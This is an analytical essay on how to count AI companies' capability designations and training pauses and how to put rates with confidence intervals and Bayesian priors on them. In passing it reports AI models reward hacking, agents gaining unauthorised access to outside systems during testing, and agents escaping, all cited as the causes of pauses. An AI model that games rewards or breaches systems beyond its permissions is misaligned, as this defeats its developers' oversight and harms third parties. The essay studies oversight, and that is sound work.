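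Anthropic's account of its summer changes includes some borderline cases from earlier in the year. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the assigned task). In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Both measures took time and had a safety reason, but neither was clearly a stop in training, since Anthropic describes the first as a return to an earlier version of the model and the second as a stop to changes in the environments. A sensible rule is to leave such cases out of the main count and list them separately, so that readers with a broader definition can add them back.

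### When accounts of the same event conflict

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The same day, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. Forkast, a news site, dated that determination to August 7. OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until September 1.

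OpenAI's wording may have contributed to the mistake. Later in the August 18 post, the company wrote that "we have determined that Astra models may have" a critical level of capability. A reader who overlooks "may" would mistake the flag for a designation. Axios kept the "may" when it reported the same news. But Forlini also attended a press briefing at which, by her account, OpenAI's chief scientist treated the threshold as met, so she may have had more information than the post provided.

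OpenAI halted work on Astra in response to a warning. Dating the designation to August 7 makes it look as if the company was instead following its rules for a Critical model.

Sources give different dates for the announcement of Anthropic's summer pause. The company published its account on August 31, but Axios reported on September 1 that the post had appeared "today". OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, is also dated September 1. A monthly count based on those two sources would put the pause in September, although it followed incidents that became public on July 30 and August 4. A count should use the date of the decision where a company gives it, and record the announcement date in a separate column.

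Axios's report also listed the transfer of about 150 product engineers among the changes after the incidents, but according to Anthropic, that effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. The transfer and the halt to most new product features therefore belong to a separate episode in the spring, before the incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, gave the correct April date but described the pause too broadly, as a pause in training unreleased models. Anthropic said it had paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for those models.

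In November the confusion was over what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson reported that the company was "pausing the release of its latest AI model" and gave the delay as six weeks. The six-week delay was to pretraining a model that did not yet exist. Anthropic also delayed releases, but Amodei did not say for how long in the passage Johnson quotes. Ortutay correctly reported a training delay, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguished the training delay from the release delays.

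Most of these conflicts disappear if the person counting ranks the sources before reading them:

1. The developer's own dated document about the event, such as a post, system card or securities filing.
2. Exact quotations from that document elsewhere.
3. Reporters with their own access, through briefings, interviews or company statements.
4. Summaries of other people's reporting, including incident databases.

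When two sources conflict, the entry follows the higher-ranked one and includes a note about the disagreement. An event that appears only in the third group can stay in the count with a label, since companies don't announce everything. An event that appears only in the fourth group should stay out of the count until someone finds the original source.

A company's own account ranks first only because the company knows what it decided and when. An outside investigator with access to the evidence is more credible on whether a safeguard worked or how serious an incident was. When two documents from the same company conflict, the later one is usually the better guide to what happened, and the earlier one to what the company was willing to say at the time.

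Even the best source leaves some doubt. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company can check that, so the entry can only record the reason Anthropic gave.

### When a company rewrites its framework

Suppose a developer gives ten models the same test. Two score above 80, the threshold for a designation, and three score between 60 and 80. If the developer then adds a lower threshold at 60, the same scores would lead to five designations instead of two.

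Now suppose the old policy required a pause whenever a model passed 80 before its safeguards were ready, and this happened once. If the new policy only requires managers to consider a pause, they might decide against it. If they did, the rate of designations would have more than doubled and the rate of pauses would have fallen to zero, with no change in the models.

Companies have made both kinds of revision. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. The new policy's reasoning, quoted by Axios, is that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and at the time its Responsible Scaling Officer, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not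 happened.

The revision might also affect designations. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of responsible scaling policies, argued that the old commitments put pressure on staff to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments. If that's right, weakening the promise to pause could make designations more common, because a designation would have milder consequences for the company. Anthropic's designation for AI research came nine months after the revision, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic's research was also speeding up, and we can't separate the two causes from a single case.

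In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework. These sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover significant but less severe risks. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for models that might evade oversight. A model that would have received no designation in March could receive one in May. Google can also move its alert thresholds, so it might flag one model but not a later one that is equally capable.

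OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could have similar effects. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would bring together safeguards across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current framework. If the new version includes triggers based on how a model behaves as well as what it can do, some kinds of pause that now fail the strictest definition above would meet it.

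xAI provides an example where the effect of a revision is visible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, scored above the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity. Under the draft, a reader could have recorded a model over the line. Under the final version there was no line.

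Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. They also found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. This affects the count because a reader can't code a commitment as broken if the company never firmly made it.

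The best protection is to code every event twice, once under the framework in force at the time and once under a single definition used for the whole period. If only the first series changes, a revision to the framework is the likely cause. This works only where companies publish test results in enough detail for someone else to apply the single definition, which they often do not.

### What to divide by

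OpenAI made three of the five designations in the main table: High in biology, High in cybersecurity, and Critical in cybersecurity. The table below divides that count by four measures of exposure. The numbers of releases and assessments are invented for illustration. The other two measures come from the nineteen months of the record and from the three domains and two thresholds in OpenAI's framework.

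| Exposure | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 15 (invented) | 1 in 5 |
| Assessments, one per release and domain | 45 (invented) | 1 in 15 |
| Developer-months | 19 | 1 every 6.3 months |
| Domain–threshold combinations | 6 | 1 in 2 |

Releases are the easiest to count. Anthropic, for instance, has published a list of all Claude models in order of release. But a count of releases leaves out withheld models, which may be the ones that caused concern. One withheld model is Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic wrote a 244-page system card, according to *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on AI governance. Dividing restricted releases by public releases would count Mythos Preview in the numerator but not the denominator.

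Counting assessments comes closer to counting the chances for a designation, since a company can hardly designate a model it hasn't assessed. But not every release gets its own assessment. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, but assesses later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. It may skip the full assessment for a release to a few trusted testers. It also runs lighter checks on many intermediate versions, so Google might have made a handful of assessments in a year or a great many, depending on whether those checks count.

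Anthropic's search for past security incidents shows how much the choice of denominator can change a rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in about 47,000 runs. It then searched far more widely and confirmed four incidents, one more than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of that search as 481 million transcripts, which makes the rate one in about 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower.

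Neither figure is wrong. The first is how often this happened when a model had a possible route to the internet. The second covers much more activity, most of which probably offered no such route. The first is the better measure of risk in a badly sealed test, and quoting the second as evidence that such tests are safe would be misleading.

A developer-month is one developer operating for one month. It is a good unit for measuring how often pauses happen, because a pause can affect models that don't exist yet, as Anthropic's did in November. Developer-months can also be counted without information from the company, though the person counting still has to decide which companies to include. The three companies in the main table contributed 57 developer-months and made five designations, or about one every 11 developer-months. If all twelve companies with published frameworks had been included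 for the whole period, the same five designations would have amounted to one every 46 developer-months.

The last row counts each combination of developer, domain and threshold as a single opportunity. This fits a count of first-time designations because each combination can produce only one. The rate must eventually fall as combinations are used up, and OpenAI has already used three of its six. Adding a level to a framework also changes the denominator immediately, as Google's two tracked levels did, before any model has come near the new level. OpenAI's High and Critical designations in cybersecurity may not be separate pieces of evidence, because one model builds on another, and no choice of exposure solves that problem.

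### Testing whether two readers agree

To test whether these rules are clear enough, two people need to apply them separately. Both would work from a codebook, which is a written set of rules with a fixed list of things to record. The entry for OpenAI's August 7 announcement might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and announcement | August 6 and August 7, 2026 |
| Framework version | Preparedness Framework, 2025 |
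| Domain and level | Cybersecurity, Critical |
| Kind | Flag, added safeguards, pause (internal use) |
| Basis | Not ruled out, on preliminary tests |
| Trigger for the pause | Framework threshold |
| Best source | OpenAI's own post |

Suppose two readers judge whether each of 20 company documents reports a designation. Both say yes to 4 and no to 11. The first reader alone says yes to 3, and the second alone says yes to 2.

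They agree on 15 of the 20 documents, or 75%. That sounds respectable, but two people who mostly say no will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reader said yes to 7 documents (35%) and the second to 6 (30%). If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% of the time and both would say no 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5% of the time, so they would agree 56% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.43. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved, so 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more than chance.

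The two readers counted 7 and 6 designations, but they agreed on only 4, and at least one of them saw a designation in 9 documents. Anyone who treats either total as fact ignores this range from 4 to 9, which is an uncertainty of more than a factor of two before any statistical uncertainty is added.

Twenty documents are also too few to measure kappa well. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.86, so the readers' agreement could be anywhere from little better than chance to very good. When escalations are rare, simple percent agreement is almost meaningless. If each reader said yes to only one document, and they chose different ones, they would agree on 90% of the documents, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

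The five disagreements can show how to improve the codebook. For example, if the three documents that only the first reader coded as yes were all precautionary designations, the codebook probably needs a clearer rule about precautions. If both readers had counted those three, kappa would have been about 0.79. The readers would then need to test the new rule on documents they have not already discussed.

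Stelling and colleagues used a different procedure for their 780 scores. One researcher scored most of the criteria and a second scored the rest. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. That makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't measure how much two people scoring separately would have disagreed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree, and they published their reasoning for every score so others could check it.

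A high kappa wouldn't prove that a count is right, either. Two readers who relied on Forlini's article would wrongly agree that OpenAI had designated Astra by August 18.

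## What can zero, one or three events say about a rate?

Even if readers agree on a count and an exposure, and the public record is complete, quite different underlying rates could have produced the same record by chance. A developer with a 10% chance of restricting each release would still have a 28% chance of restricting none of twelve releases. The methods below show which rates are compatible with the record, using only the count and the exposure and no prior belief about the rate.

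### Two models of how events happen

The **binomial model** suits events that can happen at most once per opportunity, such as a restricted release. Suppose a developer releases n models, and each has the same probability p of being a restricted release, regardless of what happened with the others. The probability of exactly k restricted releases is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

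The fraction in brackets is the number of orders in which k restricted releases could occur among n releases, and the rest of the formula is the probability of each order.

The **Poisson model** suits events that can happen at any time, such as pauses. If pauses happen independently at a steady rate of λ per year, the probability of exactly k pauses in t years is

P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

Here λt is the expected number of pauses. This model doesn't require a list of opportunities, and it allows for two pauses in the same month. When opportunities are many and events are rare, the two models give nearly the same answers.

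Either formula is called a **likelihood** when the count is fixed and the rate varies. It then gives the probability of the observed record at each possible rate. For example, if a developer restricted 3 of 12 releases, the probability of that record is 9% when p is 10%, 26% when p is 25%, and 5% when p is 50%. The likelihood is highest at the observed share, so 25% is the best single guess, but 10% and 50% are both hard to rule out.

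### Why the textbook interval fails at zero

Introductory courses usually teach the Wald interval. With p̂ as the observed share, the 95% version is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The standard 95% interval for a proportion, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), runs from 0.5% to 49.5% for 3 restricted releases out of 12. For 1 out of 12, the lower limit is −7%, which is impossible. For 0 out of 12, p̂ is zero, so the square root is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the developer is certain never to restrict a release.

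People sometimes treat a record of zero events as proof that the risk is zero. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of a series of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because no failures had been reported at the site. An opponent replied that the risk could be very small but never zero. Breitung and Maes set out to determine how small the risk was.

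The failure at zero makes the Wald interval unreliable for rare events. If the true probability of a restricted release is 5%, 54% of twelve-release records will contain none, and the interval will miss the true value in all of those records. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 46% of the time. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against using the Wald interval in general.

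### The rule of three

A better approach to a record with no events is to find the highest probability that could still plausibly have produced it. Each release has probability 1 − p of being unrestricted, so the probability that all n are unrestricted is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When none of 12 releases was restricted, the 95% upper limit on the probability that a release is restricted is 22%. If the true probability were any higher, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time.

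Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. In *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion*, Wei, He and Tong (2020) trace this shortcut, the "rule of three", to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Releases, none restricted | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
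| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

The shortcut is cautious because it always gives a slightly higher limit than the exact formula. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a restriction is below 5%, a developer would need 59 releases without one. At six releases a year, that would take almost ten years.

If events follow a Poisson process with a rate of λ per year, the probability of none in t years is e^(−λt). Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate of almost exactly 3/t. Google DeepMind has no pauses in the event table. Its framework dates from May 2024, so the record covers 30 full months, or 2.5 years, and the upper limit is 1.2 pauses a year. OpenAI paused training twice in the 35 months after it published its own framework, or about 0.7 times a year. If Google DeepMind's underlying rate were the same as OpenAI's, it would have had an 18% chance of recording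 no pauses, so their absence is weak evidence that Google DeepMind is less willing to pause.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, and using it as a best estimate would greatly exaggerate most risks. Some analysts who need a single number pretend that one event happened. Breitung and Maes object that this treats a record with no events almost the same as a record with one. *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) proposes roughly 1/(2.5n) instead, which is 3.3% for 12 releases. It also discusses an older method, which uses the probability that would give a 50% chance of seeing no events, here 5.6%. With so little data, the best estimate depends heavily on the method, so anyone who publishes a best estimate should also publish the upper limit.

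### Exact and Wilson intervals

Once there has been at least one event, a reader usually wants a lower limit as well. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any count. For 3 restricted releases out of 12, its limits answer two questions:

- How low could p be before 3 or more restricted releases had only a 2.5% chance? The answer is 5%.
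- How high could p be before 3 or fewer had only a 2.5% chance? The answer is 57%.

The 95% interval is therefore 5% to 57%. These limits have no simple formula, but *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) shows how to calculate them from the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets include. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 10) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 9) gives the upper.

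Statisticians call this interval "exact" because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves instead of an approximation. Its **coverage**, which is how often the method produces an interval containing the true value, is at least 95% whatever that value is. The 95% describes the method over many uses, not the chance that the true value is between 5% and 57% in this case.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, is an approximation that avoids the worst faults of the Wald interval. It contains every value of p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed share, so it doesn't shrink to a single point when the observed share is zero. For zero events in n releases, its upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 24% for 12 releases.

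| Restricted releases | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 24% | 0% to 26% |
| 1 of 12 | −7% to 24% | 1.5% to 35% | 0.2% to 38% |
| 3 of 12 | 0.5% to 49.5% | 9% to 53% | 5% to 57% |

The Agresti-Coull method is quick to calculate by hand. It adds two restricted and two unrestricted releases to the record, then applies the Wald formula. This changes 3 of 12 to 5 of 16 and gives an interval of 9% to 54%, close to the Wilson interval.

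The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true probability is. Among 12 releases, the number restricted must be a whole number from 0 to 12, so there are only thirteen possible intervals, and coverage jumps up and down as the true probability changes. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes the resulting graph as a saw-tooth. To keep the lowest points of the graph at 95% or more, coverage has to be above 95% almost everywhere else. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) found that the method's average coverage was far above the stated level in small and medium-sized samples.

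Many statisticians consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too cautious. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes the Wilson interval as a compromise between Clopper-Pearson and the Wald interval, which is too narrow. But Wilson intervals can miss the true value too often when events are rare. With 12 releases and a true probability of 3%, Wilson intervals contain the true value the intended 95% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson intervals contain it 99.5% of the time. If the true probability is 1.4%, the Wilson figure drops to 84%, because the interval for a single event starts at 1.5%, just above the true value. The Clopper-Pearson figure is still 99%.

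An analyst who is confident that p is near zero can do better than either the Wilson or the Clopper-Pearson interval. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) shortens the Clopper-Pearson interval so that its coverage is 95% on average over the values of p that the analyst expects. For values near zero, the adjusted intervals were shorter than Wilson intervals and had better coverage. But they can perform badly if p is outside the expected range, and the analyst's expectation is a kind of prior. For published escalation rates, the unadjusted Clopper-Pearson interval is probably the best default, because an interval that is too wide does less harm here than one that is too narrow.

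For 0 of 12, the table gives a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 26%, while the earlier calculation gave 22%. The table's two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the earlier limit puts the full 5% at the top. Breitung and Maes complain that the lower limit can't be wrong when the count is zero, so the 95% interval is really a 97.5% interval. But Quigley and Revie point out a problem with switching to the one-sided limit only after seeing a zero. A method used only for clean records always gives the same answer for a given n, so it's unclear what its stated confidence means. The solution is to decide before counting whether the question needs one limit or two.

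### How often do AI companies pause training?

Nine rows in the event table include a pause. Four involve a release or internal use, and five involve training. OpenAI's summer slowdown accounts for two of those five, the two-week stop in reinforcement learning and the delay to the company's largest run, which OpenAI announced together. Counting them as one leaves four training pauses, two by OpenAI and two by Anthropic.

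Three of the four events followed something specific that models had done or scored; the exception is Anthropic's November delay. Under the strictest definition, only OpenAI's summer slowdown counts, provided that the slowdown includes the August 7 halt.

A count of two is also defensible. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded from the September incident that OpenAI's security improvements after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. A reader could therefore count OpenAI's two pauses as a single episode in which the first fix failed, and Anthropic's summer pause as the second event.

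The exposure period is the 38 months from October 2023, the first full month after Anthropic published its framework, through November 2026. The event table covers only the second half of that period, so the count assumes there were no training pauses in the first half. Press reports support this assumption for the two companies that later paused. Forlini described OpenAI's summer pause as its first in AI development for safety reasons, and Nolan called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal one. Neither report rules out an earlier pause at a smaller company.

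Three pauses in 38 months, or 3.17 years, is a rate of 0.95 a year, with an exact 95% Poisson interval of 0.20 to 2.8 a year. As with Clopper-Pearson, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more pauses would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. In Excel, CHISQ.INV(0.025, 6)/2 gives 0.62 expected pauses and CHISQ.INV(0.975, 8)/2 gives 8.77, and dividing each by 3.17 years gives the two limits.

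| Training pauses counted | Number | Rate per year | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 1.26 | 0.34 to 3.2 |
| Those that followed something models had done or scored | 3 | 0.95 | 0.20 to 2.8 |
| The same, with OpenAI's two pauses as one episode | 2 | 0.63 | 0.08 to 2.3 |
| Those triggered by a framework threshold | 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 to 1.8 |

The best estimate in the first row is four times the one in the last, but all four intervals include every rate from 0.34 to 1.8 a year. Anyone who quotes only the best estimate will report a very different rate depending on which definition they use.

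These intervals are too wide for most forecasts. If pauses occur at a rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − e^(−λ). With three recorded pauses, the best estimate of that chance is 61%, but the interval runs from 18% to 94%.

More pauses would narrow the interval only slowly. With three events, the upper limit is 14 times the lower one. It would fall to twice the lower one after about 35 events, which would take 37 years at 0.95 events a year.

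A first event changes the best estimate of a rate more than it changes the interval around it. *First time seeing a rare event*, a short statistical essay, describes someone who has seen thousands of dogs and then finds one with two tails. The estimated probability jumps from zero to 1/N, where N is the number of dogs, an infinite relative increase. In the exact Poisson calculation, however, the two-sided interval for the expected number of events moves only from 0–3.7 to 0.03–5.6. Similarly, the first training pause showed that companies sometimes pause, but it was weak evidence of how often they do.

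### What an interval leaves out

All of these calculations assume the count is correct. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates OpenAI's September incident to September 2 instead of September 20, but this error doesn't affect the estimated rate, because both dates are within the 38 months and a Poisson rate depends only on the total. Errors about which events to include matter more. After the July incidents, Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anyone counting all pauses, including pauses in testing, would have to decide whether those stops were separate events or part of the summer training pause.

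The choice of period can also introduce error. If the period began in May 2025, when the event table starts, the same three pauses would be spread over 19 months instead of 38. The rate would double to 1.9 a year and the interval would become 0.39 to 5.5. Ending the period in November 2026 also raises the broadest count, because Anthropic announced its latest delay on the last day of that month. Choosing a period after seeing when the events happened can bias a rate in either direction, so the start and end dates need a reason unrelated to the events.

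The Poisson model also assumes that one pause doesn't make another more likely, which is doubtful here. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own incidents. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw both companies' summer pauses as a direct result of an open letter. In the letter, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed.

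Suppose the four training pauses came from two shocks, each of which caused two pauses. The interval for the rate of shocks is then 0.08 to 2.3 a year, which means 0.15 to 4.6 pauses a year. Treating the four pauses as independent gives 0.34 to 3.2 pauses a year, which is much too narrow if the pauses shared causes. Using all nine pause rows from the event table would be worse, because much of the apparent precision of the resulting interval, 1.3 to 5.4 a year, would come from counting the same episodes repeatedly.

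The assumption of a steady rate looks doubtful too. At the end of June 2026, the industry had gone 33 months without a known training pause, so the one-sided upper limit on the rate was 1.1 a year. Three pauses then began between July and September. Even at that rate, the chance of three or more in those three months would have been about 0.3%.

The interval describes only the pauses that become public. If companies disclosed half of their pauses, the best estimate for all pauses would be 1.9 a year instead of 0.95, and both ends of the interval would double. A longer record wouldn't correct this, because if companies still disclosed only half, the interval would narrow around half the true rate.

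## How much does the choice of prior decide the answer?

Most people know a little about a rate that a confidence interval leaves out. For example, nobody who follows AI companies thinks a company is as likely to restrict nine in ten of its releases as one in ten. Bayesian statistics expresses that knowledge as a prior and combines it with the record to get a posterior, the distribution for the rate after seeing the data. But two analysts with the same record can get different answers if they choose different priors, and the gap can be large when the record contains no events.

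### Priors as imaginary observations

In the binomial model, the usual prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its two numbers work like a record of imaginary releases, with a restricted and b unrestricted. Updating adds the real releases to the imaginary ones. If a developer has restricted k of n releases, then

posterior = Beta(a + k, b + n − k)
posterior mean = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

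The posterior mean is also the probability that the next release will be restricted.

The Poisson model uses a gamma prior in the same way. A Gamma(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* events in *b* years, so after *k* real events in *t* years the posterior mean is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *t*). The engineer who expects a lift to break down once a year might be about as confident of that as someone who had seen two breakdowns in two years. Adding the four real breakdowns in two years makes six in four years, or a posterior mean of 1.5 a year.

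Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the result usually choose a default prior. One default, the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no imaginary releases, so the posterior mean equals the observed share. It fails when the count of restrictions is zero, because the posterior is then not a valid probability distribution. All its weight piles up at a rate of zero, as if a restriction were impossible.

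The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), adds half a restricted release and half an unrestricted one to the observed counts. Its advantage is that it gives equivalent answers whether an analyst works with probabilities, odds or another scale. But it favours probabilities close to 0% and 100%, so when the record contains no restricted releases, the weight near 0% reinforces the low rate that the data already suggest.

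The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is less neutral than it sounds. It treats every probability as equally likely, which means starting with a 50% chance that the developer restricts more than half of its releases.

An informative prior represents what someone already expects. For example, Beta(1, 9) suits someone who expects about one release in ten to be restricted and is as confident of this as if they had seen ten releases. An informative prior is misleading if the expectation came from cases that are not comparable.

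The table gives the posterior mean for two records of twelve releases, with the 95% upper limit in brackets.

| Prior | Imaginary releases | 0 of 12 restricted | 3 of 12 restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | None | No valid posterior | 25% (47%) |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | ½ of 1 restricted | 3.8% (15%) | 27% (48%) |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 of 2 restricted | 7.1% (21%) | 29% (49%) |
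| Informative, Beta(1, 9) | 1 of 10 restricted | 4.5% (13%) | 18% (33%) |

The uniform prior gives nearly twice the Jeffreys estimate when there are no restricted releases, but only 6% more when there are three. This is because the uniform prior adds half an imaginary event more than the Jeffreys prior, which matters less when there are more real events.

The informative prior gives an estimate about a third lower than the uniform prior does for both records, because the two priors contain the same number of imaginary restrictions and differ only in the number of imaginary releases. The gap shrinks as more releases are observed, regardless of how many restrictions they include, and would be about 6% after 120 releases.

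### Candid or conservative?

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that default priors are a poor choice for records with no events. Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, that has caused no serious reactions in 167 people. The established agent causes them in 15 of every 10,000. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Default priors of the Jeffreys and uniform type give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on how many imaginary patients they include. Winkler and colleagues say that nobody can call the analysis objective when the results differ this much.

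They instead start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent is less than five times as risky. The beta distribution that fits both statements carries as much weight as observing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the data from the 167 real patients gives an estimated risk of 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

That estimate is somewhat suspect because it implies that the new agent is about seven times safer than the old one, based on a record that the old agent would have matched 78% of the time. The prior is worth only 0.042 imaginary reactions, which puts most of its weight on risks very close to zero, so even a short clean record lowers the estimate a lot. An informative prior can therefore mislead because of its shape, even if its average is reasonable.

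Their other example shows how an estimate that looks conservative can understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to be ill, her father needed the test's false-positive rate, but nobody had yet seen a false positive. Using the rule of three's upper limit looks cautious, but a higher false-positive rate makes illness seem less likely, and the result is only about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. Using the observed rate of zero makes it certain. A Beta(1, 999) prior, based on information about the test and the views of medical experts, gave 5.3%.

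Pause rates have the same problem. A high estimate is cautious for an investor in data centres, who loses money if training stops, but reckless for a legislator who is counting on companies to stop voluntarily. Since no estimate can be conservative for both, Winkler and colleagues recommend being candid by using everything known about the rate, reporting the whole posterior, and letting each reader take from it the figure they need.

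Breitung and Maes defend the uniform prior as a default because its 95% intervals contain the true probability exactly 95% of the time on average, and are as short as such intervals can be. But their average gives equal weight to every probability from 0% to 100%, so it is of little use to someone who is sure the event is rare. Quigley and Revie make roughly this objection, noting that the uniform prior pulls estimates of rare events towards 50%.

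Engineers face the same choice with prototypes and very reliable parts. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) count default priors such as Jeffreys among the pessimistic methods and say that using data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results. They also describe a compromise in which the analyst sets the prior's mean from experience but otherwise keeps the prior as vague as possible. For a rate over time, this amounts to adding half an imaginary event to the data, along with an imaginary period of observation chosen to match that mean.

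For AI companies, the best argument for a default prior is trust. A developer that chose its own informative prior could choose one that made its record look good, and outsiders would struggle to prove that prior wrong. Publishing the results from both priors would show readers how much the informative prior changes the estimate.

### Reporting a range of priors

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way to avoid choosing a single prior. In his imprecise beta model, the analyst decides only how many imaginary releases to add, usually called s, and lets the share of them that were restricted be anything from none to all. Each possible share gives a different posterior, and the analyst reports the lowest and highest results:

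lowest posterior mean = k / (n + s)
highest posterior mean = (k + s) / (n + s)

If the prior has the weight of one imaginary release, the estimate ranges from 0% to 7.7% for 0 of 12 and from 23% to 31% for 3 of 12. With the weight of two, the ranges are 0% to 14% and 21% to 36%. At each weight, the two ranges are equally wide in percentage points. But the highest estimate for 3 of 12 is less than twice the lowest, while for 0 of 12 an analyst can't tell whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

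This range shows only how much the best estimate depends on the prior, not the statistical uncertainty in each posterior. The model is less neutral than it looks, because someone has to choose s. The Jeffreys prior is in the set with s = 1 and the uniform prior in the set with s = 2. Including Beta(1, 9) would require s = 10, and the range after a clean record would then be 0% to 45%. If no events have occurred, the lowest estimate is zero however many releases there have been, which reflects the evidence but doesn't help a forecaster who needs a number.

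### When the record contradicts the prior

Ordinary updating produces no warning when the prior and the data disagree. Suppose an analyst is so confident in a rate of one in ten that they use Beta(10, 90), and the developer then restricts 6 of 12 releases. The posterior mean is only 14%, because the prior carries as much weight as a hundred releases and the data include twelve. That estimate is close to neither the 10% the analyst expected nor the 50% observed.

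The simplest protection against a bad prior is to calculate how surprising the record would be if the prior were right. Under the weaker Beta(1, 9) prior, a developer would restrict at least 3 of 12 releases about 17% of the time, which is no cause for concern. It would restrict at least 6 of 12 only 1.7% of the time, so a record like that should lead the analyst to re-examine the basis for the prior.

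Another method extends Walley's approach by varying the strength of the prior while keeping its mean at 10%. If the prior carries the weight of anywhere from 1 to 100 imaginary releases, a record of 1 escalation in 12 releases gives estimates between 8.5% and 9.8%, while a record of 6 in 12 gives estimates between 14% and 47%. A wide range therefore shows that the recorded rate is far from the prior mean.

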